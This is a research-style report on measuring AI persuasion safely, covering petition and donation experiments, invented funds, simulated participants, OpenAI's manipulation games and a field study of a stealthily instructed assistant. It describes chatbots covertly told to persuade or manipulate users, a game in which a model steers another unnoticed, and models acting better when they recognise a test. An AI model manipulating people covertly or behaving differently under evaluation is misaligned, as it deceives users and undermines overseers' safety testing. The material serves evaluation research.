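Researchers could adapt the bookshop to investments by offering invented funds, as Google DeepMind did, and randomly choosing which ones the chatbot promotes. This would show how many people the chatbot persuades to buy, but an invented fund has no market price to move. Researchers could estimate the effect on prices separately by comparing the extra purchases with a recorded order book.

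Suppose a deceptive chatbot raises the percentage of users who buy an invented stock from 10% to 15%, and each buyer spends $200. Among 1,000 users, that adds 50 buyers and $10,000 of demand. All 400 shares on offer in the small company's order book would cost only $4,110, so the extra buyers would use up the whole supply. If a company had $1 million of shares on offer at the current price, the same demand would not immediately change its share price.

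This calculation leaves out people who would copy the purchases or repeat the chatbot's claims, and the cryptocurrency experiment suggests they could matter more than the original buyers. It also leaves out new sellers attracted by a higher price, and it may overstate how much of their own money people would spend. The estimate is therefore too rough to predict a price, but it can identify markets so thin that even a modestly persuasive chatbot could move them.

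## How can real donations, petitions and personal decisions be measured safely?

Besides investment purchases, researchers would like to observe other actions directly, such as signing petitions and donating. People can say they support a cause and then do nothing for it, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that in other fields, effects on attitudes have not always matched effects on behaviour. But unlike answers on a scale from 0 to 100, these actions have consequences outside the questionnaire. A signature adds to a real petition, and a donation leaves someone with less money.

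Offering people a real action can affect outsiders even if nobody persuades anyone. If researchers show a petition to the control group, some people who would otherwise never have seen it will sign it.

### Who bears the consequence?

Suppose a chatbot asks participants to give £1 to an animal shelter. The researchers can supply the £1 as a bonus, so that participants don't spend their own money. They can let the donation stand, because an extra pound for a shelter harms nobody. They can also cancel it after the debriefing and return the money, or just record that the participant clicked "donate" and send nothing.

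A bonus limits what anyone can lose, but it is still the participant's money. People may also be more careless with an unexpected bonus than with their wages.

Letting participants' donations go through works best when few people oppose the charity. A pound given to a campaign group has little effect by itself, but it funds one side of a political argument.

Recording a click without carrying out the donation or signature protects outsiders completely, but participants have to believe that the click is real, so the researchers must deceive them. If the researchers send the donations to a real charity, they can be honest about where the money goes, but the experiment then affects people outside it.

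### Real signatures on real petitions

In their study of political action, Hackenburg and colleagues randomised 8,412 British adults in September 2025 and 10,317 in March 2026. After removing people who dropped out or failed an attention check, they analysed 8,000 and 9,950 responses. Some people took part in both experiments, so the 17,950 responses came from 14,779 people.

Each experiment used eight petitions from real organisations. One, from the Electoral Reform Society, called for seats in parliament to match how people vote. Another, from Compassion in World Farming, called for an end to the suffering of mother pigs. About four in five participants talked with a chatbot instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group talked with a chatbot about a neutral subject, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on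 average.

Everyone could then sign the petition. Signing meant entering a name and email address, agreeing to receive updates from the organisation and clicking a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. They also measured several actions involving money, some of which let participants choose GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator.

| Action | What it cost the participant | Effect of the persuasive chatbot |
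|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition, 2025 | Name and email address | 12.8 points more likely |
| Signing the petition, 2026 | Name and email address | 19.7 points more likely |
| Giving part of a bonus of £0.50 to £4 to the organisation, 2025 | Bonus money | £0.08 more on average |
| Clicking up to 100 times to raise 3p a click for the organisation, 2025 | Effort | 2.3 more clicks |
| Leaving the money with the organisation instead of moving it to GiveWell, 2025 | Nothing | 11.3 points more likely |
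| Directing 25p to the organisation, not to GiveWell or nobody, 2026 | Nothing | 6.1 points more likely |

The clicking result is the weakest. It depended partly on a petition about child poverty, and without that petition the result could have been due to chance.

The signatures were real, and the researchers passed each name and email address to the petition website without keeping a copy. This was good for privacy, but it meant they could not easily have withdrawn signatures later. They debriefed everyone at the end but do not report withdrawing any. A participant who regretted signing after learning what the chatbot was for would presumably have had to contact the organisation.

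By a rough calculation, the persuasive chatbots produced about 800 extra signatures in the first experiment and 1,600 in the second. That is 100 to 300 for each of the ten petitions across the two experiments, plus any signatures from the control group. A few hundred names on a charity's website probably make little difference. They could matter more on the UK Parliament's petition site, where a petition needs 10,000 signatures to get a government response. Researchers could check this much as Slough checks elections, by comparing the number of participants with the number of signatures a petition still needs.

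It would be safer for researchers to hold each signature until after the debriefing and then ask the participant whether to send it. They could measure persuasion by the first click and submit only confirmed signatures. Salvi and colleagues did something similar in their bookshop, where participants could change their choice after learning which books were sponsored. The researchers would have to store names for a few minutes, and participants would briefly believe that their signature had already been sent, but these seem minor drawbacks if they make the action reversible.

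### Did changing minds lead to action?

The conversations changed opinions as well as behaviour. In the second experiment, they raised support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations. But the chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship. It was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment (five models, each with three kinds of instructions) and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

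Those correlations are too imprecise to rule out a fairly strong link. With only 15 versions, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.5. With eight strategies, the interval for a correlation of 0.18 is about −0.6 to 0.8. The correlations also compare versions of a chatbot, not individuals, so they don't show whether people who changed their minds were more likely to sign.

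The results for particular instructions are more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the chatbot to provide facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the effects on signing were almost the same, at 12 and 13 points. In the second, providing facts was among the best approaches for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the chatbot combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

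One likely reason is that the chatbot affected people differently. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Someone who already wants electoral reform doesn't need convincing, but may never have got round to signing a petition.

A company that tests a chatbot's safety by measuring only opinions could wrongly conclude that it has little influence. The strategy that changed opinions least raised support by just 0.02 SD, but every strategy raised petition signing by at least 16 percentage points.

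### One pound for Save the Children

The institute's study *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) included an experiment with a less divisive cause, Save the Children. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The 2,888 participants exchanged text messages with Claude, a canvasser, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were texting a human. Afterwards, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

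People who talked with the fundraising AI gave 21.3p more on average than the control group, while people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6p more. The AI raised about 3.2 times as much extra money per person, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p gap between the AI and the canvassers is more precise (confidence interval 11.3p to 18.1p). The canvassers had to type, so they might have done better face to face.

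The researchers supplied the bonus, but the participants gave up money they could have kept. No participant could lose more than £1. The AI raised about £325 extra from 1,528 people, and the canvassers raised about £67 extra from 1,019. Few people will object to Save the Children receiving this money, but some participants may have given less to another charity as a result.

The bonus donations in the petition study are harder to defend on these grounds, even though the extra money came to only about £500. Several recipients, such as Liberty and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, campaign on disputed political questions.

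In September 2026, about four and a half months after the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave returning participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. A small lasting effect is still possible, but there is no sign that one conversation permanently changed how much people gave.

### Google DeepMind's invented charities and supplements

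Akbulut and colleagues protected outsiders by inventing almost everything that participants could act on. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, testing public policy, finance and health separately in the United States (3,749 participants), the United Kingdom (3,590) and India (2,762). Each experiment compared a control group, which was given cards, with groups using two versions of the chatbot. The first version had only a covert goal, and the second was also told to manipulate.

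The policies were real, such as work requirements for Medicaid in the US and farm subsidies in India. After the conversation, participants could say whether they wanted to sign a petition anonymously and whether they wanted to donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a non-profit that shared their view. The non-profits did not exist, and the researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody could look the non-profits up.

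In the finance experiments, participants received an extra bonus, $1 in the US, which they could keep or invest in the strategy they had just chosen. The researchers told them that an invested bonus might double, stay the same or lose half its value, and used a quiz to check that they understood. No investment took place, and US participants could lose at most 50 cents. In the health experiments, people could exchange part of a bonus for a three- to seven-day trial of their preferred supplement, but the supplement was fictitious, so nobody could take it.

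The percentages below come from the participant counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. "Changed sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the chatbot.

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a covert goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: would sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave up bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
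| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbots changed beliefs much more than behaviour. They clearly increased interest in petitions and investment of the bonus, but the other differences in behaviour could have been due to chance. In the health experiments, the manipulative version persuaded more people to switch supplements, but hardly any more people were willing to pay for one.

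The petition result also needs careful interpretation because participants saw only a petition that matched their final opinion, and the researchers apparently counted it only if it also matched the side the chatbot or cards had argued for. Changing someone's opinion could therefore raise the count without making anyone more willing to sign petitions. The British petition study measured signing more independently of belief, because participants saw the same petition whatever their opinion.

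To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check every policy conversation for eight tactics. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups were the most common. The checking model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones, so its counts of manipulative replies are approximate. The researchers did not count tactics in the finance and health conversations, where the instructions did detectably affect some beliefs. The finding that more manipulation brought no more success is therefore based mainly on the policy conversations.

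Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to act on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. This comparison combines people who read cards with people who used the chatbot, so the Indian participants may have been readier to act in general rather than more influenced by the chatbot.

Inventing the recipients protected outsiders well, because no real campaign or company gained signatures or customers. But it deceived participants, who believed until the debriefing that they were supporting a real organisation. Akbulut and colleagues do not say whether participants got back the money they had given up. Researchers who use this method should return all of that money, since no real charity would lose by it.

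### Do small, safe stakes predict larger decisions?

None of these experiments put much at risk. Hackenburg and colleagues say the actions they measured required relatively little of participants, and the donation study includes a similar warning about larger or recurring gifts.

The petition study randomly varied the size of the bonus, which gives a little evidence on whether the chatbot's influence changes with the amount of money at stake. Overall, the chatbot raised donations by £0.08. It raised them by £0.12 for people with £2 or £4, which implies about £0.04 for people with £0.50 or £1. As a share of the average bonus, that is about 4% for the larger amounts and 5% for the smaller ones. The chatbot's influence did not fall sharply as the stakes rose, but £4 is a very small sum, and the comparison is rough because the figures are rounded.

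A simple model shows why researchers can't just scale up the results. Suppose the most each person would give to a charity follows a bell curve with a mean of £2 and a standard deviation of £10, where a negative value means the person would have to be paid to support it. Suppose also that a chatbot adds £3 to everyone's figure.

| Size of the request | Would give without the chatbot | Would give with it | Increase | Extra money per person asked |
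|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 54% | 66% | 12 points | £0.12 |
| £20 | 3.6% | 6.7% | 3 points | £0.62 |

Someone who tested only the £1 request would greatly overestimate how many people the chatbot could persuade to give £20, but underestimate how much money it could raise. In the model, people also think no harder about £20 than about £1. In practice, they may check the facts or ask a friend before giving £20, which would reduce the chatbot's effect further.

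The finance experiments hint that people are more cautious with their own savings than with a small bonus. The chatbots raised the share of people who invested the bonus by 8 to 10 percentage points, but raised the share who asked to see an adviser about their own savings by only 2 or 3, which could have been due to chance. However, these actions are different in kind, and asking for professional advice may itself be a sign of caution.

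Experiments with small stakes could also understate the danger. Fraudsters persuade some people to hand over their life savings, often after weeks of contact and by exploiting loneliness or fear. A ten-minute chat about a £1 bonus can't reproduce that relationship, and researchers should not try to cause participants such large losses.

Researchers can raise the stakes somewhat without participants losing their own money. For instance, each participant could decide how to divide £100 between themselves and a charity, knowing that the researchers will carry out one in every 100 decisions, chosen at random. This costs £1 per participant on average, the same as giving everyone a £1 bonus. People may take a one-in-100 chance less seriously than a guaranteed £100, but the researchers could vary the amount and see whether the chatbot has less effect when more money is at stake. If the effect shrinks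 steadily between £1 and £100, that would be a good reason not to apply the £1 result to decisions about someone's savings.

Some personal decisions, such as stopping a medicine, are too dangerous to carry out at any scale. Researchers can still measure an early step that they can reverse, such as a request for an appointment, and cancel it after the debriefing. But many people who take such a step would never go through with the decision. The petition study also suggests that the most persuasive chatbot at one stage may not be the most persuasive at the next.

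## Can simulated people and recorded conversations replace live participants?

Researchers have started to use simulated people in some persuasion tests, because nobody is harmed if a simulated person gives away their life savings or stops taking a medicine. They have also started to reuse old conversations whose outcomes they know. Neither kind of test can change an election, a price or a forum while it runs. But results from simulations apply to people only if the simulations respond as people would, and so far they do so only partly. They predict fairly well which of two messages will work better, but are much worse at predicting how well either will work and on whom.

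### How a simulated persuasion test works

Suppose researchers want to know how well a chatbot argues for a congestion charge. They write a profile for a language model to play, such as a 58-year-old nurse who drives to work and rates the charge at 30 out of 100. The chatbot argues for the charge over several rounds of messages, and the researchers then ask the simulated nurse for a new rating, which might be 45, a rise of 15 points. They repeat this with several hundred profiles, and run control conversations on another subject to check whether ratings change even when the chatbot doesn't argue for the charge.

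This procedure doesn't show that a real nurse would have moved by 15 points. To check, researchers need data from people who had the same conversations or read the same messages. They can then compare the simulated and real groups on the average change, the spread of answers or the ranking of several chatbots, or compare each simulated person with a particular human. A simulation may do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another.

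The simplest profiles contain only demographic facts such as age, sex, income and party. Argyle and colleagues drew attention to this approach in 2023 by showing that a model given these profiles could reproduce many patterns in how groups of Americans answer surveys.

A digital twin is a more detailed simulation of one real person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes two large efforts to build them. One team interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. Another team created Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 people who each answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. A twin built from this dataset is given about 128,000 characters of information about the person it simulates.

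Researchers can also change the model itself. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, made models' predictions more accurate by training them on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, used a language model for only part of the simulation. Their software stores a simulated person's beliefs as a network of linked probabilities. A language model splits each persuasive message into claims and judges which beliefs they affect, in which direction and how strongly. A fixed rule then adjusts those beliefs and calculates the effect on the main opinion, and the language model puts the result into words.

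### OpenAI's closed tests

OpenAI used two games between language models to test o1, a model it released in December 2024. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays a target who has just received an imaginary $100 and is supposed to spend it rationally. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the released version of o1 got a payment in 27% of 1,000 conversations and took 4% of the available $100,000, or about $15 per payment. A version without the safety measures got a payment in 24% of conversations but took 5% of the money, or about $21 per payment, so which version manipulates better depends on whether one counts payments or dollars.

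In MakeMeSay, one model receives a secret codeword, such as "crate", and tries to get another model to say it. The first model loses if it uses the word first or if the other model can work out afterwards what the word was. The o1 models outperformed GPT-4o by roughly 20%. The game tests whether a model can steer a conversation unnoticed, which is useful for manipulation. But the other model can say "crate" without giving anything up or changing its mind.

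In a third test, OpenAI collected archived posts from r/changemyview and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models write their own replies. Human evaluators rated how persuasive the replies were, from 1 to 5. After 3,000 ratings, GPT-4o and the o1 models were at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of human writers, meaning that a randomly chosen AI reply had roughly an 80% to 90% chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one.

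No AI reply appeared on the forum, so this test avoided most of the harm of the secret experiment there. But the evaluators judged arguments against other people's opinions, which is not the same as changing their own.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still runs any of these tests. Its *o3-mini System Card* shows that it was still using human persuasion tests in early 2025, but it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework that April. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits the framework to risks that meet five criteria, including being measurable and "instantaneous or irremediable". The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives ratings under the framework for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. The safety overview of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention persuasion.

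Outside researchers still use both games, because OpenAI published the code. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran them and seven other automated persuasion tests on the same 15 models. The rankings agreed little, which suggests that the tests don't all measure one general ability to persuade. The average correlation between the rankings from the eight most reliable tests was 0.25, and among the five frontier models it was 0.00. Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests.

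Part of the disagreement comes from refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests but refused every game of MakeMeSay, and its refusals were scored as zero. (OpenAI chose the game partly because it expected that asking a model to play wouldn't break any rules.) In another test, models had to write paragraphs supporting false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly because it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it argued for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

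A low score in a two-model game can therefore reflect a model's refusal to manipulate rather than a lack of skill. A safety team needs to distinguish the two, because someone may find a way round the refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that excluding direct refusals raised the average correlation only to 0.34, so most of the disagreement must have other causes. One may be that tricking a simulated target into paying takes different skills from persuading it to eat less meat.

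### How closely do simulated answers match real ones?

Researchers have doubted synthetic respondents almost since the idea was first proposed. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with those from a large American election survey. The averages were close, but the simulated answers varied less than real people's and shifted with small changes in the prompt's wording.

Language models seemed to do better at predicting the results of experiments. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 US survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real ones, and predicted them at least as well as human forecasters did. In a commentary on the version since published in *Nature*, Steve Bickley of Queensland University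 of Technology points out that GPT-4 often ranked treatments well but estimated effects about twice as large as the real ones.

Many of these experiments compared short texts, which suits a language model. Other kinds of study have been harder to predict. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested predictions for 276 field experiments. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on AI-led interviews that reviews this research, reports that the predictions were about 78% accurate and were weaker in some areas, including complex social issues.

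The largest test of digital twins is less encouraging. Peng and colleagues invited people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset to take part in 19 new studies and gave each person's twin the same questions. The studies had 164 outcomes, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. The researchers also tested models that had less information about each person:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's real answers |
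|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. Even random answers score 0.629, so this measure makes any simulation look good. The correlation is more informative because it shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. The correlation of 0.20 is weak.

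Earlier studies reported much better figures, such as 85% for the interview-based twins. That score is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If people repeat their earlier answer 80% of the time and the twin matches it 68% of the time, the score is 68 ÷ 80 = 85%. The comparison is fair, but Peng and colleagues note that the interview data are not public, so others can't check how far the interviews had already covered the test questions.

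Changing the model hasn't solved the problem so far, though newer models may do better. The 2025 study also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation from any version was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

### Good averages with the wrong people behind them

Even the twins' averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying about ten people. For many persuasion tests, though, it matters more that the twins' answers varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

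A simulation can match the average change in opinion and still misrepresent a chatbot's effect if simulated opinions vary less than real ones. Suppose real opinions of the congestion charge follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation (SD) of 25, while simulated opinions have the same mean but an SD of 10. A chatbot raises every opinion by 4 points in both groups. In standard deviations, the effect is 4 ÷ 25 = 0.16 for people and 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 for the simulation, so the simulated effect looks two and a half times as large. But if only those above 80 would sign a petition, the share who would sign rises from 11.5% to 14.9% among real people and from 0.1% to 0.5% in the simulation, where the chatbot looks almost harmless.

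Real people's responses to persuasion may also fall into distinct groups. Moore and colleagues asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. Of the 84 people whose answers they sorted, 44 hardly changed their opinion, while 40 changed it a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back. A simulation in which everyone changes their opinion a little could match the average without resembling anyone in either group.

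Simulations can also miss differences between subgroups. Suppose a message raises support by 6 points among Democrats and lowers it by 2 among Republicans. With equal numbers of each, the average gain is 2 points. A simulation could match that average by moving everyone up by 2, and the researchers would miss the backlash among Republicans. *The AI interviewer* also summarises a study by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are cases where one factor (such as party) changes the effect of another (such as the message).

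Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. On questions with a correct answer, the twins also tended to get it right when the people they represented did not. This is a serious weakness in a manipulation test, because the people most at risk may be those who don't know that a claim is false, and a well-informed twin would make them look less vulnerable than they are.

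### Simulated people who agree too easily

The evidence suggests that how easily a language model is persuaded depends on the model, despite the reputation language models have for agreeing with whoever is talking to them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from an archive of r/changemyview. In each pair, one reply had earned a delta, which marks a changed view, from the post's author and the other hadn't. The researchers told eight models to play the post's author and judge whether each reply had changed their view.

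The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, when tossing a coin would have been wrong 50% of the time. Their errors went in different directions:

| | Accepted replies that had changed the author's view | Accepted replies that had not | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real authors | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% | 80% |
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% | 33% |

The published error rates of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GLM-4.7 imply that a persuader using the same words on both would look more than twice as successful against Gemini. All the models became more resistant when told to judge as outside observers instead of playing the author.

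People may also find deltas hard to predict, since a delta can depend on the author's mood or on which reply they read first. So these results don't prove that a human stand-in would do much better. But the models consistently favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, even though replies that brought in new material were more likely to persuade the authors. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals, which are a large part of many manipulative conversations.

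Moore and colleagues found that repetition alone could sway simulated people. They included a deliberately bad persuader that only repeated one sentence saying the claim under discussion was true or false. Against an ordinary simulated target, this persuader ranked second out of six, ahead of four frontier models. It ranked first against a target whose prompt also described how its beliefs were connected, but last against the belief network. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved an ordinary target from 0.027 to 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the repeated sentence moved it to 0.92.

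The belief network looks much more sensible here, though the evidence that it behaves like a person is weak. It scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary target, but the judge was another language model. It was barely more accurate than the ordinary targets at matching the final beliefs of people who had started from similar positions. The researchers also didn't test the six persuaders on people, so although their results show that the ranking depends on the choice of target, they don't show which ranking is correct.

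The danger grows when developers train or select a persuader by its success against a simulated target. Suppose they try 100 prompts, of which 99 contain reasonable arguments and one makes the chatbot repeat itself. If repetition works on the target, they will pick the one prompt that would fail with people. Automated training would search far more widely and could find quirks in the target that nobody had thought to look for. A high score after such a search is weaker evidence that the persuader would work on people than the same score from one that was not trained or selected against that target.

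### Experiments the model already knows

A language model may have read about an experiment during training, and can then repeat the published result without simulating anyone. Peng and colleagues found a likely example in the default effect, people's tendency to keep the option already selected. Their twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new version.

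Hewitt and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was relying on memory and found that its predictions remained accurate for experiments published after its training data ended, so memory can't explain all of its success. Memory remains a concern for any test built on famous studies or old public conversations, including the r/changemyview archive. A model that writes a reply to an archived post may have seen the reply that persuaded the post's author. Researchers can avoid this by using experiments that are unpublished or newer than the model, as long as they check again when they switch to a later model.

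### A correct ranking with the wrong sizes

Suppose researchers test four chatbots on people and in two simulations. The figures show how far each chatbot moves opinion, in points out of 100:

| | Real people | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Chatbot 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Chatbot 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Chatbot 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |

Both simulations have a correlation of 1 with the human results, so they rank the chatbots in the right order. But if a company adds safeguards to any chatbot that moves opinion by more than 5 points, it would add them to two chatbots based on simulation A, all four based on simulation B, and none based on the human results. The correlation of 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues found therefore doesn't rule out simulated effects that are far too large.

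Researchers can correct the simulated effect sizes if they have some human results, but results for one chatbot aren't enough. If they had tested only chatbot 1 on people, they would know that simulation A gives 2 points when the true effect is 1, but not whether it doubles every effect or adds a point to each. Chatbot 4's corrected effect would be 4 points if the simulation doubles effects and 7 if it adds a point, and the company's limit lies between the two. Testing chatbot 4 on people as well would show which correction is right.

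The correction may then fail for a chatbot that works in a new way. If a fifth chatbot scores 12 in simulation A by repeating itself, halving the score gives 6, but the chatbot's effect on people might be close to zero.

### Tasks for simulation, and the human check

Simulation seems best suited to screening. Suppose researchers have 50 prompts and want to find the most persuasive. Testing them all on people, with about 400 in each group and 400 in a control group, would take 20,400 participants. If they use a simulation to choose three prompts, they need only 1,600. Ideally, they would also test three of the rejected prompts, chosen at random, for a total of 2,800. If the rejected prompts do as well with people as the chosen ones, the simulation isn't helping. Detecting small differences would take larger groups, but screening would reduce the number of participants by a similar proportion.

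This also protects outsiders, because fewer people hear persuasive arguments about a real issue. Simulation is useful for simpler checks too, such as whether a chatbot stays on topic, invents facts or gives away its hidden goal. Researchers can replay participants' past messages to try out a new version of the chatbot.

The other good use of simulated people is measuring propensity, which depends on what the AI system does, not on how a person reacts. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) describes a test in which a language model scores each message from 0 to 100 for how much it attempts to persuade, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Dementaviciute and colleagues, summarising this research, report that models often try to persuade people on harmful topics that they would refuse to help with if asked directly. Researchers could hardly run such conversations with volunteers.

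One simulated setting isn't enough to measure a model's propensity to manipulate. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zaman and colleagues that put six models in six situations where they could manipulate. How a model ranked in one situation barely predicted how it ranked in another, with an average rank correlation of 0.055. A model may also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested, and OpenAI lists this awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. People should also read a sample of the conversations to check the automated scores and whether the simulated user wrote what a real user might.

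Simulated answers can also support a human experiment instead of replacing it. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) recommends using them as extra measurements, which make the estimate more precise while still basing it on real participants. By a standard formula, if predictions have a correlation of r with people's answers, n participants can give the precision of up to n ÷ (1 − r²) participants. With r = 0.2, as for the digital twins, 1,000 people can give the precision of up to about 1,042. With r = 0.5, the figure is 1,333. Participants' opinions before the conversation will usually predict their later answers far better than a twin can, and collecting them takes only one more question.

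Simulation is least trustworthy for declaring a model safe, which may be the decision safety teams most want it for. A low score can come from refusals, an unusually stubborn target, or a target that knows too much to fall for a lie. A high score is a reason to test on people, but it doesn't prove the model is dangerous, because some simulated targets are easily persuaded.

Before relying on a simulation to compare persuaders, researchers should test at least a few of them on people, using the same topic, length of conversation and questions. These should include a strong persuader, a weak one and one that only repeats its claim. Researchers should then check whether the simulated and human results match in the ranking of persuaders, the size and spread of the effects, and any important subgroups. They can use an invented or little-known issue to avoid putting an election at risk. They need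 to repeat the check whenever the simulated target changes, and Bickley warns that companies can alter or withdraw a commercial model without notice. Researchers can avoid that problem by using an open-weight model, which they can download and keep.

Even a test with no live participants can produce results that affect people. The *Nature* study also examined whether GPT-4 could pick out social media posts likely to reduce people's willingness to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley notes that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most damaging ones from a list.

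## How far do protected tests misstate persuasion in ordinary use?

In almost every persuasion test so far, the researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. Outside a study, someone who opens a chatbot to plan a holiday may never mention politics. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) judged that today's systems probably don't beat professionals outside the lab. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that nobody has found AI persuasion outside studies. This lack of findings is weak evidence by itself, because there is no control group for the whole public. In November 2026, Velez and colleagues published a field experiment with a control group.

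### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

The researchers built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice and file uploads, and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. Participants did small paid tasks on the platform for four weeks, such as planning trips, to get used to it. Those who already used another AI system could bring over a summary of their preferences.

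On August 4, 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups. The issue was universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.

| Group | People | August 5 to September 28 | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Chatbot with a hidden instruction about UBI | Autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary chatbot | Autumn |
| Overt | 632 | Ordinary chatbot | UBI, with a chatbot that argued against the participant's view |

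The hidden instruction told the chatbot to watch for conversations that touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. The chatbot was then to mention UBI in passing and add one or two sentences opposing the participant's own view of it. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only if there was a natural opening. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subjects they liked.

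After eight weeks, the stealth group had moved 0.034 SD towards the side the chatbot argued for, compared with everyone who used the ordinary version. The 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069, so the effect is only just distinguishable from chance. One overt conversation moved people by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much.

Velez and colleagues also treated a question about payments of $1,500 a month as an imaginary ballot measure. The hidden instruction changed the vote by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, though the true figure could be anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7. The overt conversation changed it by 21 points. The participants came from the same pool and the issue was the same, so unusually stubborn people or an unusually hard topic can't explain the difference.

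### Where the missing effect went

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter at least one mention of UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested questions about money and the economy to its home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had held at least one conversation that mentioned UBI.

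Some of those mentions hedged or never argued for the intended side. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the stealth group raised the share who met at least one argument for that side by 51 percentage points. If each of these people had moved as far as someone in the overt group, the average effect would have been:

0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 SD

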